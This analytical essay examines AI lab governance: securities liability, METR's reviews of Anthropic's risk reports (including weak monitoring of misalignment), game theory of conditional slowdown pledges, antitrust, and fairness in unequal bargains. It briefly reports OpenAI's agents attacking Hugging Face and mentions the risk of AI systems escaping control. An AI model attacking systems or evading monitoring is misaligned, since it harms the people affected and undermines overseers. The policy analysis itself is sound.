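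A company that sells shares to the American public has to file a prospectus. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the prospectus misstated an important fact or omitted one they needed to avoid being misled, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable unless they investigated carefully, which gives them a reason to check the prospectus before the company publishes it.

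In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic prepared to list its shares in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion to $1.45 trillion. In its prospectus, the company warned of cyberattacks, biological weapons and powerful systems escaping human control, according to The National's *AI needs more than market forces to keep it safe* (2026). Duball quotes another warning that the company may face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots.

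If a company worth $1.4 trillion sells 5% of its shares and the price falls by a tenth when a false statement about safety comes to light, the buyers lose $7 billion. If the chance of detection is 25%, the prospect of repaying them deters any lie worth less than $1.75 billion to the company. That is several times the amount deterred by the EU's largest fine in the example above.

Securities law penalizes lying, and a broken promise is not necessarily a lie. A company that writes "we may change our safety policy at any time" and then abandons the policy has told the truth. The law therefore gives companies more reason to list many risks than to reduce them. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an honest opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong, although a company can still be liable if it hides facts that undermine the opinion. Damages compensate shareholders,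 so if a breach endangers the public but doesn't affect the share price, nobody can collect anything under securities law.

### What outside evaluators can see

All of these penalties depend on someone learning what happens inside the company. In autumn 2026, Anthropic gave METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, access to unpublished material.

METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026) examined the company's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developers did not intend). METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Some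 examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR's access made a difference. An outsider with only the published report would have come away with too favourable a view, and Anthropic let METR say so in public. An auditor who reports only to a board committee would probably not have the same effect.

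METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* went further into the company's internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR also judged that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration. Five days after the assessment appeared, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that, because of what it expected from future models, it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The timing is consistent with the assessment having pushed Anthropic into a statement with legal consequences, although Anthropic may have been planning to make it anyway.

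Readers of the assessment can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and publishing the evidence might do harm. But a company with something to hide could give the same reason, and the public has to rely on METR to say whether the redactions were justified.

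METR also depends on Anthropic's permission. Anthropic can narrow or end METR's access after a harsh review, which gives any evaluator in that position a motive to be lenient, though METR's two reports show little sign of it. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can demand documents and access to a model, and can fine a company that refuses. A regulator with that power could read the redacted pages without publishing them, and the company could not cut off its access in response to an unwelcome finding.

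## Safety pledges that depend on what rivals do

A regulator that can demand documents can find out whether a lab is keeping its safety promises, but that doesn't make the promises easier to keep. If a lab has promised to slow down when its models become dangerous, how much it loses by doing so depends largely on its competitors. If they carry on, the lab loses customers and influence, and the public may be no safer. Even a sincere promise can therefore fail because of what other companies decide.

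### Two labs that could slow down

Suppose two labs each choose whether to race or to slow down and give safety work time to catch up. If both slow down, each gets a payoff of 4. If both race, each gets 2, because everybody is in more danger. A lab that slows down while the other races gets 0. The racing lab could get 3 or 5, and the outcome depends on which.

| | The other lab slows | The other lab races |
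| --- | --- | --- |
| This lab slows | 4 | 0 |
| This lab races | 3 or 5 | 2 |

If racing while the other lab slows is worth 3, each lab does best by copying the other. When the other lab slows with probability *p*, slowing is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, so slowing is at least as good as racing when *p* is at least two thirds. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. It has two equilibria, one where both labs slow and a worse one where both race. Labs stuck in the worse equilibrium need reassurance that the other will slow more than they need punishment for racing.

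If racing while the other lab slows is worth 5, perhaps because the first lab to build a much stronger model takes most of the market, then racing has an expected value of 2 + 3*p*. That is more than the 4*p* expected from slowing for any *p*, so each lab races even if it is certain that the other will slow, and both end up with 2. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*.

An unconditional promise to slow, if the rival believes it, works well in the stag hunt and badly in the prisoner's dilemma. A rival that would get only 3 by racing against a slowed lab will slow too, and both get 4. A rival that would get 5 will race, leaving the lab that slowed with 0. If the lab thinks its rival is the first kind with probability *r*, its expected payoff from promising is 4*r*, compared with 2 if both race, so promising is the better choice when *r* is above one half.

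A *conditional pledge* is a promise to act in some way only if named others do the same. Suppose each of two labs promises to slow if the other has signed the same pledge and is keeping it, and to race otherwise. If both sign, each gets a payoff of 4. If only one signs, both race and get 2, as they would have without the pledge. Signing therefore never leaves a lab worse off, even if it would get 5 by racing while the other slowed.

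The wording of these pledges matters because if two labs each promise to slow down only after the other has, both can keep racing indefinitely without breaking their word. Many treaties avoid this problem by taking effect once a set number of states have joined.

The labs also have to be able to check on each other. Suppose a lab signs and then races in secret. With probability *d*, the other lab notices in time and races too, which leaves the cheat with 2. Otherwise the cheat gets 5. Cheating is worth 5 − 3*d* on average and keeping the pledge is worth 4, so the pledge holds if *d* is at least one third. The rival's return to racing is the penalty, so no fine is needed.

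More rivals make a slowdown harder. If a single racing lab is enough to spoil it, then a lab with four rivals, each independently 90% likely to slow, has a 66% chance that all of them do, just short of the two thirds it needs in the stag hunt. A long lead makes slowing easier. A lab that could slow alone and still be ahead might get a payoff of 2.5 for doing so instead of 0, and in the stag hunt it would then slow whatever it expected the others to do.

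### Anthropic's promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company committed not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards for its capabilities, and so to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. The policy made narrow exceptions for the conduct of others. The 2023 version allowed looser limits in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. A footnote in the second version allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

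At first, rivals responded somewhat as they would in a stag hunt. Anthropic (2026) notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. It also notes that the stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse it switched on in May 2025 proved affordable. But a company gives up much less by publishing a framework than by stopping a training run, so this is little evidence that the others would have paused if Anthropic had.

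Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the promise. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from a more ambitious list of measures for the whole industry, and says of the latter that Anthropic "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that the total risk from all developers is what matters to society. If one lab paused while others carried on, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

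Anthropic's announcement gave three further reasons. Its models had come close to the policy's thresholds, but nobody could tell whether they had crossed them, so the thresholds did not persuade other companies or governments to act. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from regulation. And one company might be unable to put some of the safeguards for later models in place alone. A RAND report describes security that could stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but decided this would defeat the policy's purpose.

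The last of these reasons is the strongest, because a developer that promises to meet an impossible condition before continuing has in effect promised to stop for good. The first is weaker, because doubt about whether a model is dangerous is a reason for caution, and Anthropic had applied the stricter safeguards when in doubt.

The main argument is right if a lab that slows down alone gets a payoff close to 0. Anthropic acknowledged that it was not yet in that position, which means it withdrew the promise because of what rivals might do. Giving notice was more honest than breaking the promise later. But if the labs were in a stag hunt, the notice also signaled to rivals that Anthropic might race, giving them another reason to race.

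The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*) recounts that Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, listed the change among conduct that made him question what Anthropic stands for. Amodei answered with a list of choices that hurt the company, including the dispute with the Pentagon and the decision to hold back Mythos. Mowshowitz accepts that the harm was considerable, but thinks the company had little choice in several cases.

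### The appendix on competitors

Version 3.0 replaced the promise to pause with an appendix of commitments that depend on rivals:

| What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it then promises |
| --- | --- |
| It has, or will very soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Delay development and release as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
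| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first row follows arithmetically from a long lead. It will seldom apply, because Amodei himself says that American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The second row is a pledge conditional on what competitors can already show, not on whether they have signed the same pledge, so every lab could adopt it and wait for the others. A single secretive rival would also be enough to release Anthropic from it.

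Anthropic alone judges whether either condition holds, and it has also revised the definition of "highly capable". In February this meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, models qualify if they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress, plausibly because AI is doing the research. AI that merely kept progress from slowing down would not count.

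In November the company made two judgments about this threshold that seem to conflict but can both be true. As Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the company judged in its documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had not met the threshold, though "this assessment is uncertain", and one day later declared the threshold met in a securities filing. The first judgment was about a single model, and the second was about the direction of the company's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the early warning threshold. An outsider would struggle to tell exactly when the appendix began to matter.

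Other revisions have strengthened some parts of the policy and weakened others. In April Anthropic added that it may pause even where the appendix does not require it to, and let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it reduced the group of employees who must see the full risk reports from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders can see when a promise is weakened, but they cannot stop it.

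### OpenAI's clause

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) sets safeguards that apply by default, but OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI commits to confirming first that the risks have really changed, announcing the adjustment publicly, checking that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeping its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

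In the slowing game, OpenAI's clause is a better starting point than Anthropic's appendix, because two labs with the clause would begin by being careful and stay careful until one of them slipped, while two labs with the appendix would begin free to race. But one reckless release, perhaps of an open-weight model by a small developer, is enough to trigger OpenAI's exception. The promise to stay more protective than the rival then means little if the rival has no safeguards. The public announcement is probably the most useful of the conditions, since other labs would learn from it that OpenAI has changed course and why.

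### Calls for a joint slowdown

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic called for a coordinated, verifiable slowdown. Its co-founder Jack Clark was an author of the accompanying essay, *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic would slow only if its rivals did. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a programmer who uses Anthropic's products recalls calling this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". The description is fair in that the offer required nothing of Anthropic unless its rivals agreed. But conditional pledges are meant to work this way, so that a lab can safely make one before others sign. This also makes them uninformative about a lab's intentions, since a lab that intended to race could make the same offer if it expected a rival to refuse.

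The *Pacing the Frontier* statement, in which employees of AI companies asked for government help with pacing, followed on 28 July. Employees can't bind their employers, but they can resign or speak out, so their support makes a company's later promise a little harder to break.

Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* appeared on 12 September. He gave two reasons for his new urgency: AI had begun to help build its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. An extra year or two of work on alignment, he argued, could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

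1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it follows its own rules.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones.

Starting with evaluators makes sense because the conditional pledge can hold only if the chance of detection is at least a third. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators full access, and OpenAI followed. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls this an excellent commitment but reports that neither lab has fully kept it, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

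Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the essay, but the two governments whose agreement the third step would need did not. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", while Beijing dismissed the proposal as a "Cold War playbook".

### What the labs did in November

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to pass certain limits until they can understand and monitor their models better. He suggested basing the limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. He also published several years of OpenAI's scores.

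In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of its next model's *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company would also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make later models more capable.

| Step | Can outsiders see it? | Who decides when it ends? | What it costs the lab |
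| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's published scores | Yes | Nobody, since OpenAI can't take them back | Rivals learn how far its training has come |
| OpenAI's proposed limits | Nobody has set a limit to check | Not settled | Nothing so far |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Only through the company's own statements | Anthropic | Part of its lead |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No | Anthropic | Two weeks of its best model's help with capabilities research, each time |

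Publishing the scores was observable and had a downside for OpenAI, though it did not limit what the company may build. Pachocki acknowledged that the scores give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and models began to regularly solve long-standing mathematics problems at about 0.76.

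The proposed limits are much vaguer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date. He gave one example of a milestone, a better replacement for the monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but did not settle how to measure success or who would verify it (IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026)).

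Perplexity would also be an awkward measure. Mint's *Explained* lists weaknesses that Pachocki named, including that labs train and test on different data and that the score ignores gains from step-by-step reasoning. The second problem is serious. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which is almost three years older. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress OpenAI made in between.

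On the day Amodei's second essay came out, OpenAI said in a post that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier lab to commit to the same. The post contains no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement.

### A delay that nobody can audit

Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November start date or will see the new one. Tech Trenches mainly criticises this secrecy, and adds that Anthropic alone decides when its security and alignment work is good enough for training to begin. Anthropic also has discretion over the 14-day wait, because safety work is exempt and the company itself decides which research counts as safety research and which makes models more capable.

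The delay has one outside check. Anthropic had already told investors in October, in its prospectus, that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month, and a false statement there could lead to lawsuits. Tech Trenches therefore accepts that the company did move something. The prospectus does not show that the delay was long enough or that Anthropic used the time well.

Amodei described a six-week delay as substantial in an industry where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. But Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule. A delay can also use up much of a lab's lead and still do very little for public safety, because the other labs continue their work.

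The share price does not help us judge the cost. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day because the stock was joining MSCI's global indexes.

Anthropic also moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and safety, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Outsiders can probably check this more easily than a start date, since employees talk and change jobs, but Anthropic could move them back.

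The delay still differs from the June offer because Anthropic gave something up without waiting for its rivals. In the stag hunt, such a visible first step raises the other labs' estimate of *p*. A published log of training runs, or a statement from an embedded evaluator that training had not begun, would have made the delay a stronger signal with little extra burden.

Amodei largely accepts the criticism of self-regulation. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", and asked for a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, and would let regulators block models that pass capability thresholds without matching safeguards. It would also require a wait of 60 to 90 days before an AI could build its own successor without human involvement. Such a law would slow Anthropic's American rivals too,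 which would solve the problem the company gave as its reason for dropping the 2023 promise.

Anthropic's lobbying had not always matched this. A leaked draft bill that it promoted in Congress in October would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. A regulator with that power could hardly pace AI development, because it would have to wait until the danger was imminent. According to Tech Trenches, the speed limit in the November essay had no bill text and no sponsor. Trump opposes broad restrictions.

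### Permission to agree

Without a law, the labs would have to make the agreement themselves, and it might be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Agreements to limit output are among the clearest examples, and a joint cap on the strength of new models looks a lot like one. Anyone whose business suffers from an unlawful agreement can sue for three times the loss. In the slowing game, if each lab expected to pay more than 2 in damages, both would be better off racing.

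Good intentions are a poor defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), a professional body argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it amounted to a claim that competition itself is harmful. Courts have good reason to be suspicious of such claims. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing to hold back pollution controls under cover of a joint research programme. Labs that agreed on a pace of development could likewise use the agreement to protect their prices or shut out newcomers.

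Under antitrust law, a lab may slow down on its own, as Anthropic did, and labs may lobby together for a law that binds them all. They can probably share safety-testing methods. The September accord commits its signatories to set standards together, and Altman linked Pachocki's limits to it, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. But a president's signature on a pledge does not exempt anyone from antitrust law.

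Amodei acknowledged in September that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging, and will require government support". Several forms of support already exist:

- **A letter from the Justice Department.** The department can tell companies that it does not intend to challenge a plan. This doesn't stop private parties or state attorneys general from suing.
- **The Defense Production Act.** The law that the Pentagon considered using against Anthropic also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors, under official supervision, and gives those who follow them a defence against antitrust claims.
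- **An act of Congress.** Congress can exempt a particular agreement or impose the limit directly, in which case the labs don't need to agree on anything.

The Defense Production Act would be the quickest route to a binding arrangement between rivals, but only if the president were willing to use it. Direct legislation is slower but safer for the public, because lawmakers rather than the labs would choose the limit.

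### Checking rivals, and China

A government can also check things that rivals would never show each other. It could run every lab's base model on the same secret text, so that differences in test data would not distort the comparison, and it could inspect logs of large training runs without passing them on. The labs could then trust a pledge without revealing their methods to one another. Perplexity would still not measure the effects of work done after pretraining, so officials would also need other tests.

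Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) favors pacing releases instead of development, with a system like drug approval. One argument for this is that anyone can see when a company puts a model on sale, so no evaluator has to watch a training run. But a lab can use an unreleased model to help build the next one, which is the feedback loop that worries Amodei and Pachocki.

American law cannot bind Chinese labs. According to Amodei, American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay by every American lab would use up about 12% to 23% of that lead, so the United States could slow down somewhat without China's consent. Mowshowitz thinks it could slow down more than Amodei suggests.

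A longer slowdown would need China's participation, and Amodei's proposals on China are in tension. He wants Beijing to accept limits eventually and, in the meantime, tighter controls on the chips it can buy. Chinese critics see calls for a slowdown as a way to stop their country from catching up. Suppose a joint slowdown under strict chip controls is worth only 1 to China, because it would lock in the American lead, while a race is worth 2. China would then refuse a pledge no matter how well inspectors could verify compliance.

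Washington could make the pledge attractive to China by relaxing some chip controls, but the extra chips would also help China to race if it later broke its word. Washington could offer the chips in small batches, each depending on inspections of the last, so that neither side risked much at any one time.

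## Why weaker parties reject or abandon unequal bargains

China would have good reason to refuse a pledge that left it worse off than racing. But people also refuse deals that would leave them better off, and governments that answer to them may do the same. Economists study this with the *ultimatum game*. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money. The other accepts or refuses, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. A responder who cared only about money would take any positive offer, so a proposer who expected this would offer next to nothing.

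Real players behave differently. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% of the sum on average and responders refused 16% of offers. Most responders refuse offers of 20% or less, according to *Social preferences across different populations*. Responders refuse less often when the sums are larger, but proposers still offer more than a token amount. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, cite an Indonesian experiment in which the sum was worth three months' income to the players and only 5% of offers were below a fifth of it.

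Fehr and Schmidt explain these results with *inequality aversion*. Some people dislike having less than the other player and, usually to a lesser degree, dislike having more. In their model, being behind lowers a person's payoff by α for every unit of the other player's lead. If the responder gets *s* out of 100, the proposer is ahead by 100 − 2*s*, so accepting is worth

*s* − α(100 − 2*s*)

Refusing is worth 0, since both players then have nothing. The responder therefore refuses any offer below

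100α / (1 + 2α)

This threshold is 33 if α is 1, and 25 if α is 0.5. It never reaches 50, however large α is. Proposers can't see a responder's α, so even a selfish proposer has reason to offer a fairly large share.

### When refusing doesn't close the gap

A responder in the ultimatum game can eliminate the proposer's lead by refusing, but the state in the running example can't. Under Nash's formula the lab gets 65 and the state 35, and without a deal they get 40 and 10, so the lab leads by 30 either way. Refusing would leave the state 25 worse off without narrowing the gap, so even a very envious state should sign.

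Envy can still stop a deal that gives the state less than 35, because such a deal widens the gap:

| State's share of the 100 | The state refuses out of envy if α is above | What refusing costs the state for every 1 it costs the lab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 35 | Never refuses | 1 |
| 25.5 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

An offer of 12 raises the state's payoff by 2 but widens the gap from 30 to 76, so the state will refuse if it dislikes being behind even slightly.

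Governments probably do not envy companies in this way. Fehr and Schmidt assume that players compare themselves with each other because they enter the laboratory as equals. A finance minister may care much more about the terms a neighbouring country got than about an AI developer's profits.

Competition among the weaker parties also makes refusal pointless. Fehr and Schmidt describe a French experiment in which one proposer made an offer to several responders, and one of those who accepted was chosen at random to receive it. By the fifth round the average offer was 15%, and 71% of responders were willing to accept an offer of zero. Each knew that somebody else would probably accept, so refusing would not have prevented the unequal outcome. The experiment was small, but towns or Gulf states that compete for the same data centre are in a similar position.

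### What the other side could have offered

Matthew Rabin proposed in 1993 that people respond to intentions, and want to be kind to those who treat them fairly and to hurt those who mean them harm. A state that refuses a deal to punish a lab loses as much as the lab does if the state's share would have been 35, but it loses little if its share would have been 12.

Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, in *On the Nature of Fair Behaviour*, tested whether intentions matter by changing what else the proposer could have done. In each version of the game, the proposer could offer 2 out of 10 or choose one alternative. When the alternative was an equal split, 44% of responders rejected the offer of 2. When the alternative was to offer nothing, only 9% did. Responders faced the same payoffs both times, so a model based only on outcomes can't explain the difference. Falk and Fischbacher (2006), in *A theory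 of reciprocity*, add that people reward and punish much less when chance, rather than the other player, determines the first move.

Rotemberg's *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game* attributes refusals to responders' anger at proposers who show less than a minimum of goodwill. On this account, a responder can accept a very unequal split as long as the proposer doesn't seem indifferent to them.

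The terms a lab gives one customer affect how others see theirs. A foreign ministry paying full price can see from Anthropic's 40% discount for US government agencies that the company could have charged it less. A cut-off that Washington imposes should cause less anger at the lab. Singapore's decision to sign with Anthropic four months after the June 2026 directive fits this prediction, though Singapore relies heavily on Claude and may have signed for that reason alone.

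### Disagreeing about what is fair

Two sides can both want a fair deal and still fail to agree. Hennig-Schmidt, Irlenbusch and colleagues (2013), in *Self-Serving Use of Equity Rules in Bargaining with Asymmetric Outside Options*, studied ultimatum games in which the players had unequal amounts to fall back on. Three fairness rules explained 43% of the offers. In the running example they would give very different results:

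| Rule | Lab | State |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Split everything equally | 50 | 50 |
| Split the gains equally (Nash's formula) | 65 | 35 |
| Divide everything in proportion to the fallbacks | 80 | 20 |

Players tended to favour whichever fairness rule paid them most, and responders often refused offers. A lab might sincerely think 20 is fair while the state, just as sincerely, expects 50. In a model by Kohnz, talks break down because proposers don't realise that their idea of fairness is biased. A proposer who understood this would make a better offer.

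The weaker side may also object to how the inequality arose. Chaudhuri, Claessens and colleagues (*Luck or merit*, 2025) gave players unequal resources and let them vote on a costly system for punishing people who contributed nothing to a common fund. The poorer players stood to gain from the system but voted for it only when luck had determined who was rich. If governments think similarly, they may accept a lead a lab earned through better research but resent one they attribute to American control over chips.

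### Depending on another's will

A state can object even to generous terms if the lab is free to change them. The philosopher Philip Pettit calls a power to interfere arbitrarily in other people's lives *domination*, and argues that it wrongs them even if nobody uses it, as when a slave has a kind master. A state that cared about domination might refuse the lab's deal even if it were certain of continued access, because that access would depend on the lab's goodwill.

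*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) applies this idea to six governance arrangements. The test of *non-domination* is whether the people affected can challenge, review and overrule decisions. Rost rates the labs' voluntary commitments as "failing" because the labs revise them alone. The main example is Anthropic's May 2025 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Outside observers thought it weakened several commitments, and Anthropic did not consult the people affected. The February 2026 version, which dropped the promise to pause, is an even clearer example.

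These are one person's ratings, on a scale that person designed. Rost also acknowledges that the commitments may score badly because they are voluntary rather than because the labs' models are so capable. The test is also demanding, since almost any unregulated private supplier would fail it. But the criticism is strongest for people who are affected by a lab's safety policy without being its customers, because they can't take their business elsewhere. A ministry with a second supplier and its own copy of an open model has some practical control, even without a vote on the lab's policy.

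Rost also argues that labs hold all the power over Britain's AI Security Institute, because they can stop cooperating whenever they like. But a binding promise from Anthropic alone would still have left Britain dependent on someone else's decisions, because the White House influenced the institute's access in 2026.

### Cooperation between unequal partners

Unequal partners can cooperate for a long time without a contract, but whether they do depends on what each of them has. In *Social dilemmas among unequals*, Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019) recruited 436 people online and paired them for at least 20 rounds. In each round both players received tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiplied each contribution by that player's *productivity* and divided the pot equally. Contributing a token helped the pair but cost the contributor money.

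A player who holds back gains once and then loses the partner's contributions. Suppose the players have 75 and 25 tokens and both have a productivity of 1.6. The richer one gets back 0.8 of every token contributed, so holding back all 75 saves 15. The poorer player's 25 tokens are worth 20 a round to the richer one, who therefore needs a discount factor of at least 15/20 = 0.75 to keep contributing. Hauser and colleagues tested five combinations:

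| Tokens per round | Productivity | Discount factor needed | Rounds in which both gave everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 and 50 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.25 | 57% |
| 75 and 25 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 0.75 | 29% |
| 50 and 50 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.37 | 51% |
| 75 and 25 | 1.9 and 1.3 | 0.23 | 58% |
| 25 and 75 | 1.9 and 1.3 | No value is enough | 16% |

Pairs earned most when the more productive player also had more tokens. If both players in this version gave everything, each ended the round with 87.5, even though they had started with unequal amounts. Most of the richer players gave the same proportion as their partner, 75 tokens to the partner's 25. When the less productive player was richer, that player often gave only 25 tokens to the partner's 25. The results suggest that a lab's greater wealth need not prevent cooperation with a small state if the lab contributes in proportion to its wealth.

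Wang, Hilbe and Zhang's *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (2026) repeated the experiment in person, as part of a study with more than 1,600 participants, and found a similar result. Both players gave everything in 44% of rounds when the richer player was more productive, and in 18% when the poorer player was more productive.

Wang, Hilbe and Zhang also tried a game in which each player got a fixed reward only if their joint contributions reached a threshold. In that game, giving the players unequal numbers of tokens lowered the pair's earnings whichever player was more productive. Pairs often gave too much or too little, especially in the early rounds. The researchers suggest that the players had different ideas of a fair contribution, such as the same number of tokens from each or the same proportion. Many AI agreements resemble this game. A joint testing programme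 is of little use until it has enough money and labs, so it may fail because its members disagree over how to share the burden, even if all of them want it.

Even where inequality helps, the best amount depends on how secure the relationship is. In *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas*, Hübner, Staab and colleagues (2024) show mathematically that the division of tokens that earns a group the most is always more unequal than the one that makes cooperation most stable. For two players with productivities of 1.9 and 1.3 and a discount factor of 0.9, their formulas give the more productive player about 92 tokens and the other 8 for the highest earnings, but 69 and 31 for the greatest stability. The first division earns the pair 185 a round, and the second earns 171, about 8% less.

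People who gain least from an unequal project may not care how efficient it is. In the experiments in *Equality and efficiency shape cooperation in multiple-public-goods provision problems*, they preferred to contribute to a project that paid everyone equally. *Inequality, role reversal and cooperation in multiple group membership settings* reports that when resources were unequal, poorer players gave more to a local fund and richer players gave less to the fund they all shared, which widened the gap between them. Richer players gave more to the shared fund after several rounds in the poorer position.

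### After the deal is signed

A state that resents a deal may sign it anyway and then do as little as possible to make it work. Fehr and Schmidt argue that fairness matters more in labour markets than in most markets for goods, because an employee can respond to low pay by working less hard. A state that has signed an agreement with a lab can similarly be slow to act against local firms that copy the lab's models, or to approve a data-centre permit.

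Suppose the state can reduce the lab's payoff by 10 in this way while losing only 1 itself. By refusing the 65–35 deal, the state would have lost as much as the lab, but now it loses only a tenth as much. So a state that resents the deal too little to refuse it may still resent it enough to undermine it. That would leave the lab with 55, so the lab should offer the state 40 and keep 60 if that would avoid the resentment.

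The state can also prepare to leave, as South Korea did after Japan's 2019 export restrictions, although a government that felt no resentment might have done the same as a precaution. Retaliation through regulation is harder to identify, because a regulator can usually give a legitimate reason for a fine or an investigation. The EU passed its AI Act long before the quarrel over access to Mythos, so a fine under the Act would not by itself be evidence of resentment.

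It may be rare for weaker parties to leave an unequal bargain outright. In the nuclear safeguards system, five states may keep nuclear weapons and the others may not. Rost notes that the others have consistently objected to this, yet membership has stayed nearly universal for decades. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Other governments have stayed in but declined the stricter inspections, which are voluntary. Their reasons vary, and some may have something to hide, but an AI lab should probably expect a dissatisfied partner to likewise stay in the agreement but cooperate minimally.

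### When stability requires an unequal share

A weaker side may resent the terms that make a deal last. In the yearly deal discussed earlier, the most stable split gave 6.73 to the lab, which had less to lose, and 2.27 to the state, but the calculation did not include the effect of resentment.

If the state has an α of 0.5, its payoff falls by half of any lead the lab has over it. Under the deal the lab gets 6.73 and the state 2.27, so the lab's lead of about 4.45 cuts the state's payoff to about 0.05. After a breakdown the lab gets 4 and the state 0, which is worth −2 to the state. If the state isn't behind in the year it cheats, its payoff that year is 5, and it needs a discount factor of about (5 − 0.05)/(5 + 2) = 0.71 to keep the deal.

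| Yearly reward for lab and state | The deal holds from, without envy | The deal holds from, if the state's α is 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 and 3 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 6.37 and 2.63 | 0.605 | 0.605 |
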